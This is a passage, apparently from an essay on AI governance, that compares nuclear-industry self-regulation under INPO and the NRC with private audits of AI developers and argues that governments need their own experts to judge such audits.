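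The nuclear operators also had a strong regulator. Taylor explains that after a serious incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1985, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission examined more closely how well operators ran their plants and kept a "Watch List" of those that needed extra attention. If INPO's inspectors were too lenient with a colleague, government inspectors could still find the problem. The Illinois audits are a weaker check because they mainly hold developers to their own frameworks.

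Trout worries that governments might rely on the mutual and never develop their own expertise. He replies that private regulation can work alongside public regulation, and that the threat of government action can make private regulation stricter. That threat would work only if officials could tell when the mutual was being lenient, so the government would need its own experts who could examine the models.
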